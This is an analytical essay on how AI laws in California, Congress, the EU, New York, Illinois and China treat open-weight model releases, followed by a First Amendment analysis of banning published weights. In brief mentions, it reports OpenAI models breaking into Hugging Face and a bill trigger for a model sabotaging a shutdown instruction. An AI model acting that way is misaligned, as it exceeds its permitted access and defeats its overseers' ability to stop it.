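A law that required every AI developer to be able to shut its model down, watch for misuse and repair any dangerous fault within 30 days would in effect ban publishing weights. No developer can do this for copies on other people's computers.

The effect of a shutdown duty depends on which copies of a model it covers. If it covers only copies the developer controls, the developer can comply by switching off its own servers, but most copies of an open-weight model will keep running elsewhere. If it covers every copy, a developer that publishes the weights cannot comply, so the duty prohibits open release. Better drafting cannot remove this choice. Duties to monitor and repair models work the same way. A duty to report incidents is much less restrictive if it applies only once the developer learns of an incident.

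A law can also forbid the release of any model that poses too much risk. Such a law sets the same standard for open and closed models, but if the developer has to consider modified copies, an open-weight model will fail that standard at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

### SB 1047 and the copies nobody could shut down

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million in computing power. The bill required developers, before training such a model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly.

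The dispute was over what counted as a "full shutdown". An early draft of SB 1047, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, defined it as stopping all copies and derivatives of a model on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person". That could be anybody, so a cautious lawyer might have read the definition as covering every copy in the world. Amendments in June 2024 replaced "a person" with the developer and the operators of large computing clusters.

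According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), an amendment of June 20 limited the duty to derivatives, including unmodified copies, that were "controlled by a developer". Confusion remained because the same definition also listed "a covered model" without that limit. The final version added the limit there too, making it clear that the duty covered only what the developer controlled.

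Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, wrote in Fortune (2024) that the "kill switch" would "shackle open-source development", because programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody might delete. She published this in August, after the June amendments but before the final ones. Bengio (2024) replied that the duty applied only to models under the developer's control, an exception written so that open-source developers could comply. He was right about the purpose. Li's reading had some basis in the wording at the time, but the bill that the legislature passed supports his.

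Mowshowitz, who supported strict rules, thought the exception defeated the purpose of the duty. If a released model turned out to be dangerous, the developer would switch off its own copy and the danger would remain. This criticism is fair, and the bill's sponsor accepted the weakness to keep open release lawful. The bill did try to reach other people's copies in one way, by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model. That would have covered some very large users, but nobody running a model at home.

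#### The duty of care mattered more

The bill also required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. It prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or its derivatives would cause or materially enable such a harm.

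Under SB 1047, a derivative could be a copy of a model with its safeguards removed. Only a person who spent more than $10 million on computing power for fine-tuning would have become a developer with their own duties. Since removing refusals costs far less, the original developer would have had to answer for stripped copies. Brookings notes that people could remove the safeguards of leading open models in 45 minutes for under $2.50, and that a jury might therefore find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. *SB 1047 is Amended*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that the liability rules would make open release at the future frontier "challenging, if not impossible".

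Several limits made that less likely. The bill in effect applied a marginal-risk test, because it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere and harm that the developer's release had not materially enabled. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains that a developer would not be liable if the wrongdoer could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Calvin worked for an organisation that backed the bill, but the bill's text supports this reading. The August amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar standard of reasonable care, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

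For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A court order might have mattered more. Calvin says California courts grant such orders against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, and the release of a truly dangerous model is a plausible example.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. If he had signed it, developers could have published most models lawfully, but perhaps not a future one that gave substantial help with a mass-casualty attack. Such a conditional ban is close to what the more moderate supporters of restrictions now want.

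### The AI Kill Switch Act

The shutdown duty returned in Congress two years later. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled their bill days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to write rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary could order a company to take these steps after a serious incident, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people.

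Unlike the final SB 1047, the bill does not expressly limit the shutdown duty to copies the company controls. The bill is limited mainly by its definition of a covered company. A company is covered only if it runs the AI, offers it to others through a programming interface, hosted service or "other similar mechanism", and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The AI must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A company that only posts weights for download would probably fall outside the definition, since a download is not much like a hosted service and brings in little money directly.

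The difficult case is a company that publishes a model's weights and also earns large sums by selling access to the same model. It could shut down its own service but not the copies. One clause refers to stopping the technology "of such covered entity", which suggests that only the company's own service counts. The clause on shutting down the technology does not include those words. If Homeland Security decided that the bill also covered the copies, the company would be in permanent violation, with a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $730 million a year. That annual total is more than the bill's revenue threshold for covering a company. The daily penalty for disobeying an emergency order could be ten times as high.

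The bill leaves much of this to the Secretary, who must update the definitions every year and consider, among other things, how developers make a model's weights available. It does not specify whether open release should count for or against coverage, so one Secretary could exempt publishers of open weights and the next could include them. Congress could settle this by adding the phrase that California added in 2024.

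The bill could also cover an inference provider that sells access to another company's open-weight model, if the provider earned enough. Such a provider could comply because it controls its own servers. The government could then stop large hosted copies without forbidding publication.

The bill's sponsors do not appear to be targeting open weights. In August, Lieu justified the bill by citing hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). He wanted Congress to pass it by the end of the year.

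### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including by offering the weights for download, wherever the company is based. Most of these developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts open-source developers from the first two requirements. To qualify, they must publish the weights and details of the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. A company that publishes weights under restrictive terms may therefore have to meet all four requirements.

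These exemptions do not apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models trained with less computation if it considers them equally capable.

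Some well-known open-weight models fall below the thresholds. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of chip time to train the larger gpt-oss model. At the chips' full rated speed of about 10^15 calculations per second, that is roughly 7.6 × 10^24 calculations, just under the EU's threshold. The real total was probably lower because chips rarely run at full speed.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and mitigate the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. None of these duties expressly requires the developer to keep control of every copy. Özcan and colleagues explain that released weights are hard to monitor, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models.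 The French company Mistral, known for its open-weight models, had reportedly committed to the Code by July 2025, which suggests that at least one publisher of such models thought it could comply.

The duty to mitigate could still prevent some releases. Filtering the training data might make a model safe enough in biology, but not in hacking. If tests showed that a model with its refusals removed could carry out serious attacks on infrastructure, keeping the weights private might be the only mitigation that worked. The Act would then prohibit open release of that model, even though it has no rule against open weights. The acceptable level of risk is a matter of judgement, and neither the Commission nor the courts have yet settled it for an open-weight model.

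Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate a model, and it can require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover below €500 million can be fined up to €15 million.

An order to withdraw an open-weight model would only partly work, because other people would keep their copies. The Commission can fine a developer for disobeying the order only if it did so intentionally or negligently. The developer could argue that it did neither, since it could not recall those copies. The Commission might answer that the developer was negligent in publishing a model whose risks might require a recall.

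The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold for systemic risk. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important for models due for open release, because compliance may be harder to ensure afterwards. The Commission's powers therefore matter most in the weeks before publication, although the Act does not require developers to get its approval.

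### California, New York and Illinois

After the veto of SB 1047, American states moved from forbidding dangerous releases to requiring developers to explain them. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which it calls frontier models, and imposes most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

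Such a developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

The law's wording allows open release. To "deploy" a model includes making it available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software", which is what a publisher of weights does. The framework has to cover cybersecurity only for "unreleased model weights". The law imposes no duty to shut a model down and sets no level of risk at which release becomes illegal. A company that found its model dangerous could, under this law, still publish the weights if it described the risk honestly and followed its own framework.

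A careless publisher might breach that last condition. If a company promised in its framework to monitor every user and block misuse, publishing the weights would break that promise, and the penalty can reach $1 million per violation. The company can avoid this by writing the framework with open release in mind.

The reporting duty is also manageable, because it begins when a publisher discovers an incident and does not require searching for incidents on private computers. This makes compliance easy but leaves the state poorly informed, since the developer of a closed model has logs that might reveal an incident and the publisher of weights has none.

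SB 53 defines risk more strictly than SB 1047 in one respect. It excludes risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if that information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot dismiss a danger just because an earlier open-weight model would give the same answer. This prevents a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, from escaping assessment altogether, though a bad assessment leads to disclosure rather than a ban.

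New York's legislature first passed a stricter rule. Its June 2025 version of the RAISE Act prohibited developers from deploying frontier models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Like the similar clause in SB 1047, this could have stopped the open release of a sufficiently dangerous model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but negotiated amendments, which she signed in March 2026, that replaced the prohibition with duties modelled on California's.

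The final law, in the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's definition of deployment, and its security requirements for weights again cover only unreleased ones. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and their owners before deploying a frontier model in the state. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

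The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's law expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, while California's does not. The New York clause is particularly useful to publishers of open-weight models, who could point to the person who removed a model's refusals.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it closely follows the other two laws but adds mandatory independent audits. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state senate passed it, the audits begin in 2028 and check whether developers have complied with the law's transparency rules, including their own frameworks. Auditors can check compliance for open-weight models as well as closed ones because the evidence is in the developer's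 records, not on users' machines.

Publishers of open weights face one disadvantage under these laws. All three apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes. A closed service could avoid New York's law by blocking customers there. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot, because the law covers models "operating in whole or in part" in the state, and anyone there might run a copy. However, a fine may be hard to collect from a Chinese company with no American office.

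The laws also do not cover many open-weight models. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models of any kind exceeded the 10^26 threshold in 2026, though analysts expect about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Any stricter state rule would probably begin with those models, and open-weight models are usually among them because they trail the frontier by some months. Separate federal powers, such as export controls, do not depend on these thresholds.

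### China

Chinese law has the strictest rules on what AI may produce, yet Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models. They can do so because the rules mainly govern services. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, whether the model is open or closed. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the output to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. Authorities can issue warnings, order corrections or suspend the service.

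These duties require continuing control, which the operator of a chatbot can exercise. A laboratory that only posts weights online is not obviously providing a service to the public, and the measures exempt research and development that does not reach the public in China. Someone who downloads the weights and launches a public chatbot in Shanghai takes on the duties. China thus avoids a de facto ban on open release by placing these duties on the company that runs the model.

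The Chinese government also supports open release. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating this as a promise, because Xi's next point was about ensuring "security and controllability". Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and security. The government could stop a release by legal or informal means, so its inaction over DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 implies that officials considered the risks acceptable.

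Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change officials' minds, because the best models need expensive hardware and anyone who used one to organise opposition would still have to reach people through closely watched platforms. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to do so. Officials also have to weigh such risks against the benefits of open models, including foreign users, investor attention, and pressure on American companies' high prices.

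In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would need an export licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters have to register in advance until the final list takes effect.

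The exemption covers weights that are already online, but it does not clearly cover the first release of a new model. Putting weights on a site that foreigners can use exports them, so a laboratory whose model contained a listed technology would probably need a licence first. A simplified procedure may make the licence a formality, but the government could still refuse it.

### The laws compared

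The table gives the position of a developer that publishes weights. It leaves out the separate laws on abuse imagery.

| Law | Main duty | Can a publisher of open weights comply? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Be able to shut down copies the developer controls; do not release at unreasonable risk | Yes, except for a model that is too dangerous once people modify it | Up to 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% |
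| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Be able to shut the model down; obey emergency orders | Probably, if it only publishes weights; unclear if it also sells access on a large scale | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Test the model, mitigate risks, report incidents, protect against theft | Yes, if safeguards before release are enough | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
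| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report risks and incidents | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement | Yes | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much the same, plus annual audits from 2028 | Yes | Sanctions include a bar on deployment without a disclosure statement |
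| China's Interim Measures | Keep public AI services free of illegal content | Mostly not covered, unless it also runs a public service in China | Warnings, correction orders or suspension of the service |
| China's draft export list | Get a licence to export listed AI technology | Only with the government's permission, through a simplified procedure | Not settled while the list is a draft |

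## Would a US ban on publishing weights survive the First Amendment?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress and the states from "abridging the freedom of speech". As of early December 2026, no American court had decided whether it protects publishing model weights. Courts have started to rule on other AI laws. In March a federal judge in California found that a state law requiring developers to describe their training data probably does not violate the amendment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). That law, however, does not restrict which models developers may publish.

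A judge reviewing a ban would first ask whether weights are speech. If they are not, the government needs only a rational reason for the law, and almost any safety law would pass. If they are, the judge must decide how strictly to examine the ban. Special rules also apply if the law requires people to get permission before they publish. Under existing cases, a ban on publishing all weights would probably fail if weights count as speech, while a narrower law would have a fair chance of surviving either way.

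### When is computer code speech?

The closest precedents concern software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to share it with other researchers. The State Department told him he needed an export licence for the program, for the paper describing it and even for instructions in English. A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour.

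In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Fletcher reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers to run. Cryptographers use it to express their ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that source code can also control a machine. Fletcher did not accept that even the slightest "direct functionality" could remove the protection that expression otherwise has.

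Her ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. It covered encryption source code as cryptographers use it, and she gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs. The ruling also has no legal force, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case and the government settled with Bernstein before the rehearing.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption code on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court said judges should consider what the code can do only when deciding whether the government has justified the restriction. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

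*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows that a publisher may establish that code is speech and still lose. A website had posted software that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit treated both source code and object code as speech when one programmer passes them to another, but it upheld the law against distributing the software because the law applied to what the code made a computer do.

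In February 2026 the Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that code can be speech, but that the person challenging a law has to show it. The court rejected the common summary of these cases as "code is speech". Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing firearms, had sued over a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to give such files to unlicensed residents. Judge Krause noted that robbing a bank is a very good way to teach someone how to do it, but that nobody has a First Amendment right to rob one.

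Under her test, a court considers what kind of code is involved, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code communicates, if anything. Defense Distributed lost because it included too little about its files in its complaint for the court to apply the test.

The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores, argue in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the Third Circuit's test contradicts *Junger* because it lets a judge dismiss a case over the code's function before the government has had to justify anything. They add that a federal court in Florida adopted the new test within two weeks. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and as of December 2 the justices had not decided whether to hear the case. If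 they hear it, their ruling on code for plastic pistols could also settle much of the question for AI models.

### Are weights instructions or a compilation of speech?

The leading argument against protecting weights comes from Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that anyone with basic training can follow a short program, but even a skilled engineer cannot read the numbers in a model. He says people use those numbers to make a computer do something, not to communicate with each other. He accepts that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but he does not think this makes the padlock speech.

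Trevino and Nikolich (2026) agree in *Securing the Weights*, where they call weights predominantly functional and regard sharing them as conduct. Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restricting the release of dangerous models, also agree in *Governing AI R&D*, where they compare weights to object code. They expect courts to protect training algorithms but not the resulting weights, because engineers write, read and discuss the algorithms.

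Weights would also do badly on most of the Third Circuit's list. They are numbers that only software can use, and most people who download them just want to run the model. A publisher's best answer is that some researchers study the weights themselves to learn how models work. Publishing weights shares scientific material with those colleagues, which is close to what the Second Circuit protected in *Corley*. But these researchers are probably a small minority of the people who download a popular model.

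Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He argues that weights are data, not instructions, because the instructions are in the separate program that runs the model. In a language model, the weights represent a huge body of human writing that the developer has selected. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech can itself be expressive, even when an algorithm does the sorting. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's, so Paradis thinks a developer's selection expresses a point of view.

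He also thinks it doesn't matter that people can't read weights. People can't read the pits on a compact disc either, and the government could not ban a song by banning the disc. Selling a model does not remove its First Amendment protection. In *303 Creative*, the Supreme Court treated a designer's wedding websites as "pure speech" although they were a commercial product, as Özden (2026) recounts in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*.

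The comparison with a disc is the weak part of this argument. A disc player plays the song that the musicians recorded, but a model produces answers that its developer never thought of and might reject. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, gives the example that when ChatGPT names Paul as the best Beatle, nobody at OpenAI is expressing that view. Paradis concedes that a model is much more abstract than a recording, but he replies that existing law does not require a discrete or intelligible message for protection. The protection of music without words supports him.

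The choice between these views probably depends on what the government is trying to stop. Rozenshtein's description fits better if the government bans a model because it can break into computer networks, since the developer's editorial choices are irrelevant to that concern. Banning a model because of the opinions it expresses would interfere with the editorial choices that Paradis has in mind. Rozenshtein and his co-authors agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

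Paradis's argument also covers only language models. He assumes that a model of protein folding gets only as much protection as other scientific data, so his argument would do little to protect some of the biological models that most worry safety researchers.

### What about the people who want to use a model?

The First Amendment also protects people who want to receive speech, and a ban would affect far more users than publishers. In *AI + 1A*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) gives this right to receive speech as the main reason for protecting what AI models produce.

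One of Barthold's cases, *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), is especially relevant to Chinese models. A federal law let the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because Americans have a right to receive such material without first identifying themselves to the government. A Beijing company has no First Amendment rights of its own when it publishes abroad, but *Lamont* suggests that Americans have a First Amendment right to receive what it publishes.

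Other cases bear on laws against hosting or possessing weights. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court would not let Los Angeles hold a bookseller liable for an obscene book he might not have known about, because he would then stock only books he had checked. A law that made Hugging Face strictly liable for every model its users upload would raise the same problem. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court reversed a man's conviction for having obscene films at home. Defenders of a ban on possessing weights would have to address that ruling, although Barthold admits that parts of it rest more on the privacy of the home than on a right to information.

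All this assumes that a model's output is speech, which is also unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. She was not persuaded that words strung together by a language model are speech. The case then settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

Rozenshtein accepts part of the argument from users' rights. The government could not ban the sale of a video game, even if the game's object code is not speech, because people have a right to play it. A rule that stopped people from using AI models might be unconstitutional for the same reason. But he points out that hundreds of millions of people already use closed models without needing the weights.

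Closed models can replace open ones for somebody who wants help with an essay, but not for a user who wants to keep sensitive questions off a company's servers or who wants answers that every closed service refuses to give. The ban might still be constitutional, but the government would probably have to justify the loss to those users.

### Strict or intermediate scrutiny?

If the First Amendment does apply, courts mainly use two standards. They apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of what it says. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning it restricts little more speech than it has to, and most laws fail this test. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict speech for some other reason, such as its volume or what a piece of software does. The government needs an important interest unrelated to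 suppressing ideas, and the law must not restrict much more speech than necessary, though it doesn't have to be the least restrictive option.

Governments have usually won when they regulated software for what it does. Besides *Corley*, Mark and Scher cite the case of an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software. He argued that code is speech, but a federal judge in Arizona let the prosecution go ahead. If courts follow this pattern, a law aimed at models that can carry out cyberattacks should get intermediate scrutiny at most.

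A law aimed at biological weapons is harder to classify because a biology test usually measures what the model writes, whereas a hacking test measures whether the model broke into a system. Mark and Scher consider instructions for a biological weapon to be speech and see a real chance that a court would apply strict scrutiny to a rule based on biology tests. A restriction based on hacking ability would therefore be easier to defend in court, even though the policy case for acting early is stronger for biology.

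The government's stated reasons also matter, because even a law with neutral wording can face strict scrutiny if its purpose is to control what people say. If members of Congress defended a ban on the ground that nobody can censor open-weight models, challengers would quote them as evidence of that purpose. The ban would be much safer if the government justified it by the models' measured abilities and the damage they would likely cause, and never mentioned censorship.

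#### How much would a court defer on national security?

In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny. They accepted that China might use the app to collect data on 170 million Americans, giving substantial weight to the government's predictions without demanding proof that China had already done so.

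A ban on Chinese open-weight models could work through American intermediaries, as the TikTok law does, but it would be harder to justify on the same grounds. A TikTok user sends data to the company, while a person who runs Kimi K3 on their own hardware sends nothing to Moonshot. The government would have to produce evidence of another danger, such as hacking or hidden flaws in the model. The Court also stressed that its decision was narrow and did not base it on the fear that China might manipulate what users see, so the decision offers little support for banning a model because it repeats Beijing's views.

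In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring websites with a large share of sexual material to check that visitors are adults. Adults have a right to see most of that material, and the check makes it harder. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that children have no right to the material and that the burden on adults was incidental to keeping it from children.

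A government could similarly argue that the burden on lawful users of a powerful hacking model results from keeping it away from criminals. This argument would work quite well for a rule requiring inference providers to check their customers' identities, but less well for a ban on publishing weights. An adult in Texas can still get the material by proving their age, while under a ban nobody could get the weights at all. The Court distinguished the Texas law from earlier laws that had effectively kept adults from speech they had a right to.

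Mark and Scher rely more on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful ways of resolving disputes. The Court applied a demanding standard but did not require evidence that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that the government could restrict a model release because of future harm. The inference is reasonable, but *Holder* involved direct help to named terrorist organisations, whereas someone who posts weights publicly is not working with any particular group. The Court also emphasised that people remained free to speak independently.

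### Is a licence to publish a prior restraint?

Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone has heard it. The classic kind is a court order against a particular publication. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the government sought orders to stop two newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three, saying only, in a very short opinion, that the government had not met its heavy burden. Lawyers usually quote the test of Justice Potter Stewart, who would have allowed an order only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

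The government did obtain an order blocking publication in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), against a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge thought the danger was great enough, and Congress had passed a statute covering nuclear secrets but none covering the Pentagon Papers. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed related material, which made the order pointless, and no higher court ever ruled on it.

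Weights that would clearly help someone start a pandemic might meet Stewart's standard. No weights published so far obviously meet it. GLM-5.3 is a serious hacking tool, but its release did not make any particular disaster certain, and a judge asked to block a similar model today would know that people can already download GLM-5.3. A government that wants to stop a release therefore shouldn't count on getting an emergency order and needs to have a law in place beforehand.

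A ban on publishing weights could be a simple prohibition with a penalty, or it could require a licence. Prior restraint doctrine is stricter on a licence requirement, even though that is the milder restriction. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court defined prior restraints as orders that forbid communications before they take place. A statute that punishes people after they publish does not fit that definition, although it still has to pass strict or intermediate scrutiny. Mark and Scher distinguish the two less sharply and warn that an outright moratorium would come close to a classic prior restraint.

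Licences are suspect because the official who grants them may abuse the power, or may sit on an application until the speaker gives up. The Supreme Court set out the remedy in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Fletcher summarises its requirements as follows:

- The restraint can last only for a short period fixed in advance.
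- The applicant must be able to get a quick decision from a court.
- The censor has to go to court to stop the speech and prove that it should be stopped.

The encryption rules in *Bernstein* fell well short of the procedural safeguards the First Amendment requires when the government licenses speech. Officials had 90 days to decide on a licence, but could refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. An internal appeal had no firm deadline either, and an applicant who lost it could not go to court. Export licensing for AI models would raise the same issue.

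Not every permit needs all these safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require them for permits to hold large events in a park, because the city's rules had nothing to do with what people said there. The rules still had to give officials clear standards. A licence that depended only on a model's hacking ability might qualify for this lighter treatment, but one that depended on its answers about pathogens probably would not.

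Congress can design a licensing system without knowing how a court would treat weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. Mark and Scher similarly recommend clear standards, prompt decisions, appeals to a court, and a requirement that the government justify each refusal.

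This is sensible, because the safeguards are a small burden compared with losing the whole law. But they would change how licensing works, because under *Freedman* an agency that runs out of time has to let the speech go ahead. Unlike a film, a published model cannot be withdrawn later if the agency allowed it by mistake. The agency would need to finish its tests within weeks and then convince a judge that the model is dangerous. It could probably convince a judge about hacking, where a test ends with a working attack, but less easily about biology, where its only evidence would be the model's written answers.

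### Three statutes put to the test

The table gives a forecast of how three hypothetical laws would fare, depending on how a court answered the earlier questions. The first would forbid anyone to publish the weights of any AI model. The second would require a federal licence to publish a model that scores above a set level in government tests of its ability to hack or help with biological weapons. The third would make it a crime to distribute a model made or adapted to commit a listed crime.

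| Statute | Weights are not speech | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing any weights | Survives | Probably fails | Almost certainly fails |
| Licence above a tested level of ability | Survives | Probably survives, with safeguards | Uncertain |
| Ban on models designed for a crime | Survives | Survives | Probably survives |

#### A ban on publishing any weights

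If weights are not speech, a total ban only has to be rationally related to safety, and it is. Users might still object that the ban interferes with their right to receive speech, but they could keep using closed models.

Under intermediate scrutiny, a ban on all weights is far too broad because it applies even to harmless models. In a close parallel, *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a similarly overbroad law, which barred registered sex offenders from social media sites that children could join. Protecting children is as strong an interest as a state can have, but the Court, assuming that intermediate scrutiny applied, found that the law shut people out of too much lawful speech.

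Because release is irreversible, the government has a reason to test models first, but that doesn't justify banning a model that has already passed those tests.

#### A licence above a tested level of ability

Rozenshtein, Salib and Bloomfield defended a similar idea when California was considering SB 1047. Under such a rule, a developer has to keep a model private if it fails its safety test and the developer cannot fix it. They argued that this restricts weights because of what the weights do. They compared it to a ban on open fires in a dry year, which is valid even if it stops protesters from burning an effigy. In their view, the rule would become unconstitutional if officials rejected applications without reading them or set a standard they knew nobody could meet.

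A challenger would attack the law's effectiveness. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government has to show that a restriction will directly and materially reduce the harm. If a foreign laboratory has already published an equally capable model, refusing a licence to an American company may achieve very little. The threshold for requiring a licence would therefore have to rise as available models improve, so that it covers only releases that add to the danger. The government's case would also depend on whether it could enforce the rule. Judges would probably defer somewhat to officials on these questions, as they did in the TikTok case.

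Under strict scrutiny, the challenger would also ask why closed models with the same abilities remain legal. The government has a good answer, since the operator of a closed model can block misusers and repair safeguards. It would find it harder to show that nothing short of refusing a licence would work. Careful filtering of the training data might be enough for some biological risks, and a judge might expect the agency to accept that instead.

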